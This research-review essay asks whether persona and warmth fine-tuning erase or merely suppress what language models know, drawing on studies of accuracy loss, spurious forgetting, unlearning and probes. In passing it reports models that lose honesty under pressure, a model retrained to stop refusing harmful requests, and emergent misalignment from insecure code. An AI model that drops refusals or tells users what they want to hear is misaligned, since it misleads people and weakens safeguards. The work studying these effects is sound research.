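If prompted characters are only a thin disguise, they may be a poor guide to trained ones. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Personascope*, compared the two using a pair of scores from 0 to 1. Depth measures how firmly the model presents itself as the character, including when someone asks it to stop. Value drift measures mainly how far the character makes its answers more harmful. These are the results for GPT-4.1 as Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books:

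| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with the character tied to a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

A commenter on the post doubted that a short prompt could match fine-tuning and cited *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which introduced OCT and tested it on 11 characters in three small models. The researchers took 500 requests, added instructions to drop any role-play, and had a classifier guess the character from each reply. Characters set by a system prompt often reverted to a generic helpful assistant, while trained characters kept their manner best on average.

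The commenter asked whether model size explains the disagreement, since a model with 70 billion parameters may follow a system prompt much better than one with 8 billion. That is plausible, but OCT is also a more elaborate training method than the fine-tuning in *Personascope*, and its characters are mostly temperaments, such as sarcastic or loving, instead of famous villains. *Personascope* also includes requests to step out of character in its depth score, so the objection can't rest on a lack of adversarial questions.

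The results also depend on the model and the exact prompt. With a system prompt for Voldemort, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96, while Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.35. When the prompt for GPT-4.1 was "You are Lord Voldemort", without an instruction to answer in character, depth stayed high at 0.85 but value drift fell to 0.18. These results don't support a general ranking of prompting and fine-tuning.

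Neither comparison of depth measures whether facts survive. *Personascope* comes closest, with an item in which the character does a Python task and is then asked whether its knowledge of the language has limits. The fine-tuned Voldemort insisted that it must have mastered Python on its travels. In this case, the training gave the model an in-character explanation for its knowledge of Python but did not remove that knowledge.

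### What carries over to fine-tuning

A prompt can change both a model's answers and its probe readings without changing its weights, so a change in either after fine-tuning isn't evidence of erasure. Bai and colleagues found that when Llama played a historical figure, a probe's accuracy at telling whether the figure was dead fell from nearly 100% to about 85%.

Results from prompting don't show that fine-tuning works the same way, but training can produce the same kind of suppression. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained models to reply "forgot" whenever the prompt marked the answer as something to forget. Llama 2 7B replied "forgot" in 85% of these test cases, and answered correctly in 80% of cases where the mark was on something else. The right answer was present from the middle layers onwards, and the model switched to "forgot" only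 at the last layer.

However, half of that training objective rewarded the model for giving the right answer whenever the mark didn't apply, so the model had to keep the facts. Training only on in-character answers doesn't require this, so it could leave the old facts alone, damage them through interference or replace them with the character's claims.

To help separate these possibilities, researchers could give one copy of a model a character by prompt and another copy the same character by training, then ask both the same questions, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for warmth. If both copies get a fact wrong, suppression is enough to explain the error, though the trained copy might still have lost the fact. Researchers could then look for erasure or changed belief in the facts that only the trained copy gets wrong, especially those it still gets wrong outside the character.

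## Factual accuracy after training for warmth

In a study published in *Nature* in April 2026, Ibrahim and colleagues made models warm both by prompting and by training, and training reduced the models' accuracy more. In October, a second group replied that the training conversations caused much of the damage and would have done so without the warm tone. Both groups measured only the models' answers, but the circumstances in which the models answer wrongly still give some evidence about whether the facts survived.

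### The Nature study

The team trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, with the replies rewritten in a warm style. They measured warmth by using GPT-2, an older model, to compute how much more probable a reply was after words like "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes.

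They then asked questions from four sets and let the models answer in their own words:

| Question set | Subject | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as if about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 4.9 |

Disinfo has 125 questions, and the team drew 500 from each of the other question sets. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, after adjusting for differences between models and question sets. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but only some combinations of model and context reach it.

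*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, includes the grading instructions, which told GPT-4o to accept an answer if any part of it contained the right information. The errors therefore aren't just correct answers padded with reassurance. One reply from the warmth-trained GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war without US involvement, then added that the US had played a significant role in it. The model could still state the fact that ruled out its answer, but this doesn't show that it knew the right one.

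Except on Disinfo, the scores exclude replies in which a model refused to answer or said it didn't know, so a model that had lost a fact and admitted it would not count as wrong. It also means the two versions of a model weren't always graded on the same questions. The original Llama-70b refused 633 times on medical questions and the warm version 50 times, so some of the warm model's errors may be on questions that the original declined.

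### Sad users and mistaken users

The team also added a sentence about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot or the importance of the question. When the user expressed sadness, the average gap in error rate between warm and original models widened from 7.43 to 11.9 percentage points. When the user expressed admiration for the model, it narrowed to 5.24. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and when the user also expressed emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

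These averages hide large differences between models. The preprint's figures show how many points of accuracy each model lost through warmth training:

| Model | Plain question | User states a wrong belief | User is sad | User is sad and states a wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
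| Qwen-32b | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

Llama-8b gives the clearest evidence against erasure. After warmth training, it answered 70.5% of plain questions correctly but only 58.1% when the user was sad, while the original model scored about 71% in both conditions. The warm model's weights were the same in both conditions, so missing facts can't explain the 12-point difference. Belief change is also a poor explanation, since it shouldn't depend on the user's mood. The same reasoning applies to warm Qwen-32b, which fell from 73.0% on plain questions to 49.3% when the user was both sad and mistaken.

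This reasoning doesn't apply to the losses on plain questions. Mistral-Small's accuracy on these fell from 83.0% to 67.9%, and its warm version never scored above 72.5% in any context where users stated no wrong belief. The model may be warm enough to get facts wrong in every kind of conversation, or training may have erased some of those facts. Sadness also narrowed the gap for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so its average effect doesn't hold for all warm models.

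### Checks for other causes

Most of the models scored about the same on standard tests after warmth training, which suggests that the training did not broadly damage their knowledge. Mistral-Small scored 70.5% on MMLU before and after, although its accuracy on plain questions fell the most. Llama-70b's score barely changed, Qwen-32b's rose by about a point, and GPT-4o's fell from 84.3% to 82.2%. Only Llama-8b did much worse on MMLU, falling from 63.8% to 55.2%, even though its accuracy on the plain open-ended questions hardly changed. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, no model's score changed by more than 3 points.

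Answer format may explain part of that exception. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple-choice safety tests because warmth training makes models worse at following the required format. Ibrahim and colleagues graded MMLU by searching each reply for a pattern, which can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

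To test whether any fine-tuning would have reduced accuracy as much, the team trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the model and context, error rates changed by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Llama-70b's accuracy on plain questions rose by 7 points. Cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones in 79% of the comparisons.

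Finally, the researchers put the warmth instructions in a prompt instead. Qwen-32b's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions, compared with 9.7 after training, and by 9.3 points when the user stated a wrong belief, compared with 13.2. Since a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, suppression alone can produce a sizeable loss in Qwen-32b. However, these averages don't show whether the prompted and trained models missed the same questions. Llama-70b became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions with the warm prompt, so the prompt is not a reliable substitute for training.

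### The reply: the same conversations without a warm tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, objected that the Nature study lacked a neutral control. Training on ShareGPT could harm a model because its long, varied conversations differ from the short factual questions in the tests, a mismatch they call distribution shift.

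They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and made three versions. The no-tone version kept ChatGPT's original replies. The warm version rewrote them using the warmth prompt from the Nature study. The adaptive version chose a tone to suit the request: direct for factual questions, firm for users' mistakes, professional for medical or legal matters, and warm for emotional support. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version. The percentages of correct answers on the three question sets closest to those in the Nature study were:

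| Model | Question set | Before training | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| | TruthfulQA | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| | MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| Qwen3 8B | TriviaQA | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| | TruthfulQA | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| | MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | TriviaQA | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |
| | TruthfulQA | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
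| | MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |

Averaged over these nine rows, accuracy fell by 6.3 points with no-tone training, 5.9 with warm training and 5.8 with adaptive training. The warm tone therefore made no overall difference to these scores. On TriviaQA alone, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each lost 4 points more than the no-tone versions, but the warm version of DeepSeek lost 9 points fewer. With 500 questions in the set, a 4-point difference could be due to chance.

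Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. It included training questions from MedQA and GSM8K, with answers written by GPT-4o. After warm training on this data, TriviaQA scores stayed the same for Llama and DeepSeek and fell by 3 points for Qwen3. No TruthfulQA score fell by more than 2 points. A model can therefore learn from warm answers without losing much accuracy on factual questions, including trivia that the dataset didn't cover. The experiment doesn't show which change helped, because the new dataset was both smaller and closer to the tests, and it lacked a no-tone version for comparison.

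### Why the two controls disagree

The cold-tone and no-tone controls answer different questions. Suppose that the effects on accuracy simply add up. Let d be the effect of training on the conversations in their original tone, w the extra effect of making them warm, and c the extra effect of making them cold. Then

warm training = d + w

cold training = d + c

no-tone training = d

Ibrahim and colleagues measured the first two. For Qwen-32b on plain questions, the changes were −9.7 and −1.2 points, so w − c is −8.5. Warm training was clearly worse than cold training, but we can't infer d from this. The conversations might be harmless and the warm tone harmful. Alternatively, the conversations might lower accuracy by 9.7 points, the warm tone might have no effect, and the cold tone might raise accuracy by 8.5 points by making answers more direct. Cold-trained Llama-70b gained 7 points, so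 a benefit from coldness is plausible. The cold data also wasn't a neutral baseline, because GPT-4o made it by removing the warmth from the warm rewrites.

Shi and colleagues measured the first and third, so they could estimate w directly, and it was close to zero on the scores in the table. But the no-tone replies in their control are ChatGPT's original text, while the warm replies were also rewritten, which could have made them clearer or easier to learn from. That benefit could hide a drop in scores caused by warmth.

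The results with sad users are harder to explain by the reply's proposed mismatch between long chats and short questions. Warm Qwen-32b lost 9.7 points on plain questions and 20.8 with sad users, while the cold version lost 1.2 and 0.6. If the mismatch caused the errors, the user's mood shouldn't matter so much, and there is no obvious reason for it to matter only after warm training. The dispute is therefore mainly about the losses on plain questions, much of which may come from the training conversations. The additional errors with sad users look more like an effect of warmth. Testing a no-tone model with sad users on the same open-ended questions would settle much of this, but neither group both trained such a model and ran that test.

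The studies also differ in more than their controls. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as the Nature study and only small models. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies, and its warm version lost almost no accuracy on plain questions in the Nature study. Shi and colleagues also converted TruthfulQA and MedQA to multiple choice, a format in which larger models had shown little damage in the Nature study. For TriviaQA, they required answers to match the reference wording apart from minor differences in form, so a correct but chatty answer could be marked wrong.

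The prompt used during testing may also have affected the results. On ten of the eleven tests in the October study, Llama's score before training matches its score with a prompt to be concise, focus on accuracy and avoid emotional language. If the trained versions received the same prompt, it may have held back some of the warm model's usual behaviour. The prompt can't have removed the warmth entirely, because warm-trained Llama still scored well above the original for empathy on counselling questions.

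### Losses from a prompt alone

Shi and colleagues also tested eight prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B without training either model. With the warmth prompt from the Nature study, GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.732 to 0.620. This drop was larger than the drop on TriviaQA in any of their three models after warm training, even though the prompt didn't change the model's weights.

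Some of those answers may have been correct. Only TriviaQA required matching wording, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a correct paraphrase could be marked wrong. A prompt that put emotional connection above everything else only reduced the score to 0.720, so the drop may have more to do with the chatty, informal style the other prompt requested. The same warmth prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 1 point on TruthfulQA and 2 on MedQA, which are both multiple-choice tests.

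Llama showed the opposite pattern. The warmth prompt slightly raised its TriviaQA score, from 0.664 to 0.692, but lowered TruthfulQA from 0.743 to 0.579 and MedQA from 0.550 to 0.426. Warm training on ShareGPT had lowered the same model's TruthfulQA and MedQA scores by only 9 and 3 points.

Prompts can also reduce agreement with users. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. Telling them to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often to give users appropriate validation. The older models in the October study were harder to change with prompts. On questions where the user had stated an opinion, GPT-4o-mini still agreed 89% of the time and Llama 77%, even with the best prompt. But those questions were about philosophy, politics and research opinions, so agreeing with the user doesn't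 show that a model had lost or suppressed a fact.

### Honesty fell where knowledge didn't

The October study's results on MASK, a test of honesty, don't fit its title, which suggests that warmth is largely harmless. MASK prompts a model to state its belief and then pressures it to say something else, for example by requesting an article that proves the Moon landing was a hoax. The score depends on whether the model contradicts its stated belief and whether that belief is true.

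After warm training on the task-aligned data, honesty fell from 0.50 to 0.27 for Llama, from 0.31 to 0.22 for Qwen3 and from 0.68 to 0.55 for DeepSeek. Adaptive training on the same questions gave higher honesty scores than warm training in all three models, so tone seems to have mattered. TriviaQA scores hardly changed, so the results don't fit a simple claim that warmth reduces factual accuracy. They are consistent with suppression, in which a model keeps its facts but becomes more likely to generate arguments against them.

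The MASK results warrant caution because the benchmark has only 125 items. Shi and colleagues also give one honesty score instead of separate results for beliefs and statements, so a lower score could mean that the models' stated beliefs had become less accurate. Training on ShareGPT had very different effects on different models. Qwen3's honesty score rose from 0.31 to 0.63 with no-tone training and to 0.65 with warm training, while Llama's and DeepSeek's scores fell with both.

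Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 test questions and gave them to Llama, DeepSeek and their versions trained on the task-aligned data. Surprisingly, emotion raised honesty in all six models. It lowered TriviaQA scores by 4 points for the original Llama and 5 for the warm version, and by 4 points for the original DeepSeek and 1 for the warm version. Warm training did not make these models much more sensitive to emotion, whereas it had done so to Llama-8b in the Nature study. On a test of medical reasoning, emotion hurt the original Llama most, lowering its accuracy from 0.43 to 0.29, partly because the model sometimes directed emotional users to crisis services instead of answering.

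In a smaller experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model's own replies mainly for empathy. TriviaQA and MASK scores each fell by about 6 points, while MedQA rose by 2. The losses can't come from ShareGPT data, which this experiment didn't use, but this was a single run on one model.

### What the accuracy scores can settle

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training changes how models balance accuracy against other aims in conversation, which is a form of suppression. The stable MMLU scores support this conclusion, but only indirectly, because MMLU tests different facts and shows the right answer among the options. A model could recognise an answer on MMLU but be unable to recall it in an open-ended reply. A fairer test would use the same questions in both formats.

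Shi and colleagues describe some of the damage as forgetting, but their scores don't show that either. The scores fall just as much when the model retains an answer but omits it or phrases it differently as when the answer is lost.

Neither group probed the models for the missing answers, steered them or retrained them on other facts. As a simpler first check, a researcher could use the Nature study's published data to see whether a warm model correctly answered each plain question it had missed when the question appeared in any of the other contexts. Guessing rarely produces the right name in an open-ended trivia question, so most of the recovered answers would be facts still stored in the weights.

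## Whether brief retraining brings lost answers back

A recovery test could help settle what happened to the warm models' missing answers. It involves briefly retraining a model on some of its lost facts and then testing it on the others.

Deeb and Roger turn the result into a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the altered model on the held-out facts ÷ accuracy of the original model on the same facts

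Both the persona-tuned model and the original are retrained before the test. The original is included because practice can raise a score without restoring lost knowledge. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports that the small open model OLMo 2 1B recalled about 93% of a set of old facts after 25 to 30 steps of training on unrelated facts, up from 87%. Before that training, the model already ranked every answer it gained above the other possible answers, but it gave the top rank to a word that wasn't an answer at all.

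Deeb and Roger applied three removal methods to Llama 3 8B, including training on wrong answers, the one most like persona fine-tuning. They then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. With RMU, another of the three methods, the model recovered the years even when the removal was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%.

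The invented birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, were different. Their recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Guessing alone scores 25%, which would be a recovery rate of 31% if the original model scored 80%, so most of the birthdays stayed lost. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that training can remove recently taught facts more easily than facts from pretraining, which make up most of the facts that persona models get wrong.

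### A model that forgot in 150 steps

The idea that a lost answer may still be in the network is old. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Hinton and Plaut found in 1987 that rehearsing some old associations can restore others, and Kotha and colleagues (2024) restored lost capabilities in language models by changing the prompt.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a recovery test on a model whose entire training they controlled. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

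Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the earlier people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each copy for one pass through half of these questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. Copies from the end of training still scored 96%, although the model's accuracy without retraining had risen only to about 20% by then. The comparison may understate the recovery, because the retrained copies had to give the whole answer correctly, while the others had to get only its first token right.

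Half of the old questions is a lot of retraining data, but it can't have supplied the tested answers, because the invented people's details are unrelated to one another. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of loss spurious forgetting, meaning that performance falls although the knowledge is still stored. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. The first 150 steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that those steps undid the effect of that training. The 4% of answers that hadn't returned by the end may really have been lost.

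Some of the damage was preventable. Without any precautions, the model ended with 11% accuracy on the people it had learned about earlier. Freezing its lowest layers raised this to 44%, and mixing in a fifth of the earlier data raised it to 77%.

A recovery test needs several training runs. In *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Wang (2025) tries to avoid these runs by classifying a loss as spurious if the activations have changed little. But Wang chose the cut-offs empirically, and they may not suit other models.

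### Old facts that return by themselves

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, old answers come back even though the model never sees an old fact again. The researchers trained small transformers on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They gave each group a different half of the possible answers to each question, so people in A came from one set of cities and people in B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

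In a transformer with MLP layers, recall of group A went through three phases:

- **Collapse:** recall fell to 53% by step 30, when the model had learned only about a third of the new facts or fewer.
- **Recovery:** recall rose to 93% as the model learned the rest.
- **Erosion:** recall then declined slowly to 75%.

The collapse barely affected Group B. When the new people's answers came from both halves, there was no collapse, and recall of the old facts was still 94% after 1,000 steps.

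A version without MLP layers fell further, to 12%, but for 86% of the facts about group A, the right answer still ranked above every other answer in A's half. The model had switched to the new people's answers but still mostly matched the old answers to the right people.

### Why every old fact moves the same way

The researchers reproduced these phases in a much simpler network that stores facts in two matrices, W₁ and W₂. Each fact's key represents both its subject and the question about it:

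k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, and e_i is a random direction specific to fact i. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In text, the shared part comes from wording that is the same for everyone, such as "The hometown of … is". The network computes a hidden state h_i = W₁k_i, normalizes it, and uses W₂ to score each possible answer.

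Training on new facts changes W₁, which also moves the hidden states of old facts. For an old fact a, the rate of movement is

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b

where n is the number of new facts and δ_b is the error on new fact b, expressed as a direction in the space of hidden states. The dot product k_b · k_a measures how much the two keys overlap. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost at right angles, so the e parts contribute very little and the overlap is close to α for every pair. This gives

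dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together, in the same direction and at the same speed.

This common shift is large only if the errors point in similar directions. Every error pushes towards the same half of the vocabulary when all the new answers come from that half, but most of the push cancels out when they come from both halves. This is why there was no collapse in the second case. The shift is also fast. In the simulations, with α = 0.5 and 128 new facts, the shared part of the errors affected every hidden state with weight 1/2, while a new fact's own error affected its own state with weight 1/128.

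Normalization explains why the old facts come back. It rescales every hidden state to the same length, so a larger shift leaves less room for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the fact-specific part. In a simplified version of the model, the shift grows as long as

σ γ_shared > s γ_own

Here γ_shared measures how much the shift favours the right answers to the new facts over the model's current guesses, and γ_own measures the same for the fact-specific parts. At first, the fact-specific parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so γ_own is negative and the model makes smaller errors if the shift outweighs those parts. Once the model has learned the new facts, γ_own is positive and the shift interferes with the right answers. Training then shrinks the shift for both old and new facts. When the researchers removed normalization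 from the network, the old facts never returned.

### A worked example

Suppose a model knows that Ann is from Oslo, Ben from Lima and Cara from Cairo, and that it picks the city with the highest score. The numbers below are invented.

| Before fine-tuning | Oslo | Lima | Cairo | Boston | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | **6** | 3 | 2 | 1 | Oslo |
| Ben | 2 | **5** | 3 | 2 | Lima |
| Cara | 3 | 1 | **6** | 2 | Cairo |

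Now the model trains on new people who all come from Boston. A shift common to all three people subtracts 1 point from each old city and adds 5 to Boston.

| After a common shift | Oslo | Lima | Cairo | Boston | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 2 | 1 | **6** | Boston |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | 2 | **7** | Boston |
| Cara | 2 | 0 | 5 | **7** | Boston |

Accuracy falls from 100% to zero, but the order of the three old cities hasn't changed for anyone. Adding 1 to each old city's score and subtracting 5 from Boston's corrects all three answers. Someone could work out this correction from Ann alone and apply it to Ben and Cara without knowing where they live.

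The researchers made the same kind of correction to their transformer with MLP layers. They averaged the change in scores across old facts of the same type and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. When recall was at its lowest, this raised it from 53% to 99%.

Drift that differs from fact to fact is harder to undo than a common shift. Suppose Lima gains 4 points for Ann, Cairo gains 3 for Ben and Oslo gains 4 for Cara.

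| After fact-specific drift | Oslo | Lima | Cairo | Boston | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | **7** | 2 | 1 | Lima |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | **6** | 2 | Cairo |
| Cara | **7** | 1 | 6 | 2 | Oslo |

No single correction can fix all three answers. Fixing Ann's answer requires raising Oslo relative to Lima, Ben's requires raising Lima relative to Cairo, and Cara's requires raising Cairo relative to Oslo. Each person needs a separate correction, and finding it requires knowing the right answer. In this example the right city still ranks second each time, so some trace of the fact remains, but more drift would remove it.

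In the experiments, this kind of drift caused the erosion. It moved the answer for each old fact towards the answers for the new facts with the most similar keys, much like the interference Kaplan and colleagues found between similar city names. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer for a random new fact. Nothing in the training reversed the drift, which kept growing while the model still made errors on the new facts.

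How much a recovery test can restore depends partly on whether the loss is shared across facts or specific to each one. The researchers added 16 of 128 old facts to the simple network's fine-tuning data and tested the other 112. At the lowest point, recall of those 112 was 50%, compared with 17% without the additions, because the rehearsed facts counteracted the shared shift. By the end of training, the benefit was much smaller (62% against 54%) because most of the remaining loss was specific to each fact. Rehearsing a single fact had almost no effect.

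### Removing one direction from a pretrained model

These networks were built to show the effect, so the researchers also looked for it in OLMo 2 1B, which learned its facts from ordinary text. They chose 422 old facts to track and fine-tuned the model on new ones in two runs. One run used randomly chosen employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for invented people, and the other used the actual manufacturers of little-known products. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

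Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives an update for each weight matrix. Each update is a sum of simple pieces. A piece responds to one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output. The researchers then edited the model by removing the largest piece from each of 112 updates. As a control, they instead removed a random piece of the same size. The table shows how many of the old facts the model recalled, compared with 87% before fine-tuning.

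| New facts | Training step | No edit | Largest piece removed | Random piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The edit restored most of the lost facts, and the random control had no effect. With invented people, recall also partly recovered during training. With real products, it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. The researchers think this is because a product gives a clue to its maker. For example, a car model suggests a carmaker, so a push shared by the new facts continues to help, and training does not remove it.

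The edit has an important weakness as evidence because it uses the original weights. Removing the entire update would restore the original model and show nothing about what information the fine-tuned model had retained. The result is still informative because the edit removes so little of the update. A typical piece makes up about 15% of the update's squared size and always writes along the same direction, so the removed pieces are unlikely to hold separate corrections for hundreds of facts.

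The edit also lowered recall of the new products at step 400, from 100% to 66%. The edited model still recalled 79% of the old facts, compared with 72% for the unedited model when it had reached 66% on the new products, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. The experiment covers only one small model, and the two sets of new facts differ in more than how predictable their answers are.

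### Models trained to forget

Unlearning is a harder test than ordinary fine-tuning because its purpose is to remove knowledge. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used six unlearning methods to make the open model Yi-6B forget research abstracts and computer code. After one pass of retraining on the removed text, accuracy on it returned to about 77% for two of the methods, compared with 78.9% originally. Retraining on related or unrelated text also raised accuracy, though more slowly, so the recovery may not be simple relearning.

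Some models that had lost performance on both the removed text and other material recovered it fully with retraining, even though adversarial prompts and worked examples in the prompt failed to bring the knowledge back. A persona model that gives the wrong answer to every prompt might therefore recover when retrained. After repeated unlearning, though, some models stayed damaged even after retraining.

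*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more targeted removal that mostly held. The researchers made a model forget facts on five topics, retrained it on two of them, and asked it 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 after 1,000. In a test on a single topic, the model was retrained on 10 of 20 questions and answered only 1 of the other 10, which is some evidence against each topic having been suppressed separately. The samples are small, but the results fit erasure better than a general tendency to withhold answers.

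The retraining data can also affect the result. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that unlearned models tend to recover removed content when fine-tuned on harmless data, and attributes this to syntax. A recovery test that fails with one style of question might therefore succeed with another.

### From new facts to new characters

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether brief retraining restores factual knowledge in a persona-trained model. Sturgeon and colleagues relied on probes, challenges and follow-up questions. In the closest experiments, researchers retrained models whose character had changed, but measured their behaviour rather than their factual knowledge.

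In one of these, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that recast it as an "absolutely obedient agent". This cut the share of harmful requests it resisted in a standard test from 100% to zero. Training it on ten refusals brought that share back to about 99%. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful, so it must have kept most of what it needed to refuse them.

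*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested whether brief retraining could reverse emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The researchers produced it in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code. Retraining on secure code for 35 small steps cut the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same number of steps on correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that the health advice may have mainly suppressed the broader misbehaviour without reversing the original training.

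A persona might hide facts by shifting the model's activations in a common direction, since its training examples contain errors on many subjects in the same tone. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides some support for this. Adding a single direction associated with sarcasm and satire caused factual errors, although the direction contained no false claims about particular subjects. A "toxic persona" direction made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase factual errors, so not every persona change has this effect.

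If a tone acts this way, continuing the persona training may not bring the answers back. The tone helps on every example, much as the type of product helped OLMo guess the manufacturer, so training may never remove the shift.

However, the experiments with a common shift taught models new facts rather than characters, and their shift raised the scores of rival answers. A warm tone mostly raises the scores of warm words, which wouldn't by itself make Lima score higher than Oslo. It would have to act less directly, perhaps by making the model begin with agreement and then stay consistent with it. Historical characters also make claims about particular subjects, which could cause fact-specific drift, so a Victorian naturalist persona might suppress some facts and erode others.

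Researchers could test recovery on questions that the original model answered reliably and the persona model gets wrong. Writing the retraining answers in the persona's tone would show whether the facts can return while the persona stays. Retraining on plain answers might restore facts only by removing the persona, though any facts that came back would still have been in the weights. Researchers should also include questions that the original model couldn't answer. If scores on those rose just as much, the retraining would be improving the model's guesses, not recovering lost facts.

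## Truth probes before and after persona training

Without a retraining test on a persona model's facts, probes applied before and after training give the closest look inside such models. Ordinary post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot, is a useful baseline because, like persona fine-tuning, it gives the model a lasting character (the helpful assistant), but it doesn't aim to make the model say anything false.

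### Ordinary post-training

Du and colleagues used causal tracing to map where models handle facts. They gave the model pairs of true and false statements that differ only in their subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and had it label each one TRUE or FALSE. For every token and layer, they replaced that single activation from the false statement with the corresponding one from the true statement and recorded log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]. If a replacement raises this number, the model's label depends on information in that activation. Replacements at the subject, the object and the final token had the largest effects.

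Post-training barely changed the maps. The correlations between the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and its finished chat version ranged from 0.981 to 0.998, and a version trained only with SFT matched about as closely. One of the seven sets of statements came from the SFT data, and its maps matched as closely as the others. However, the comparison is coarse because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels before computing the correlations, so small changes wouldn't show.

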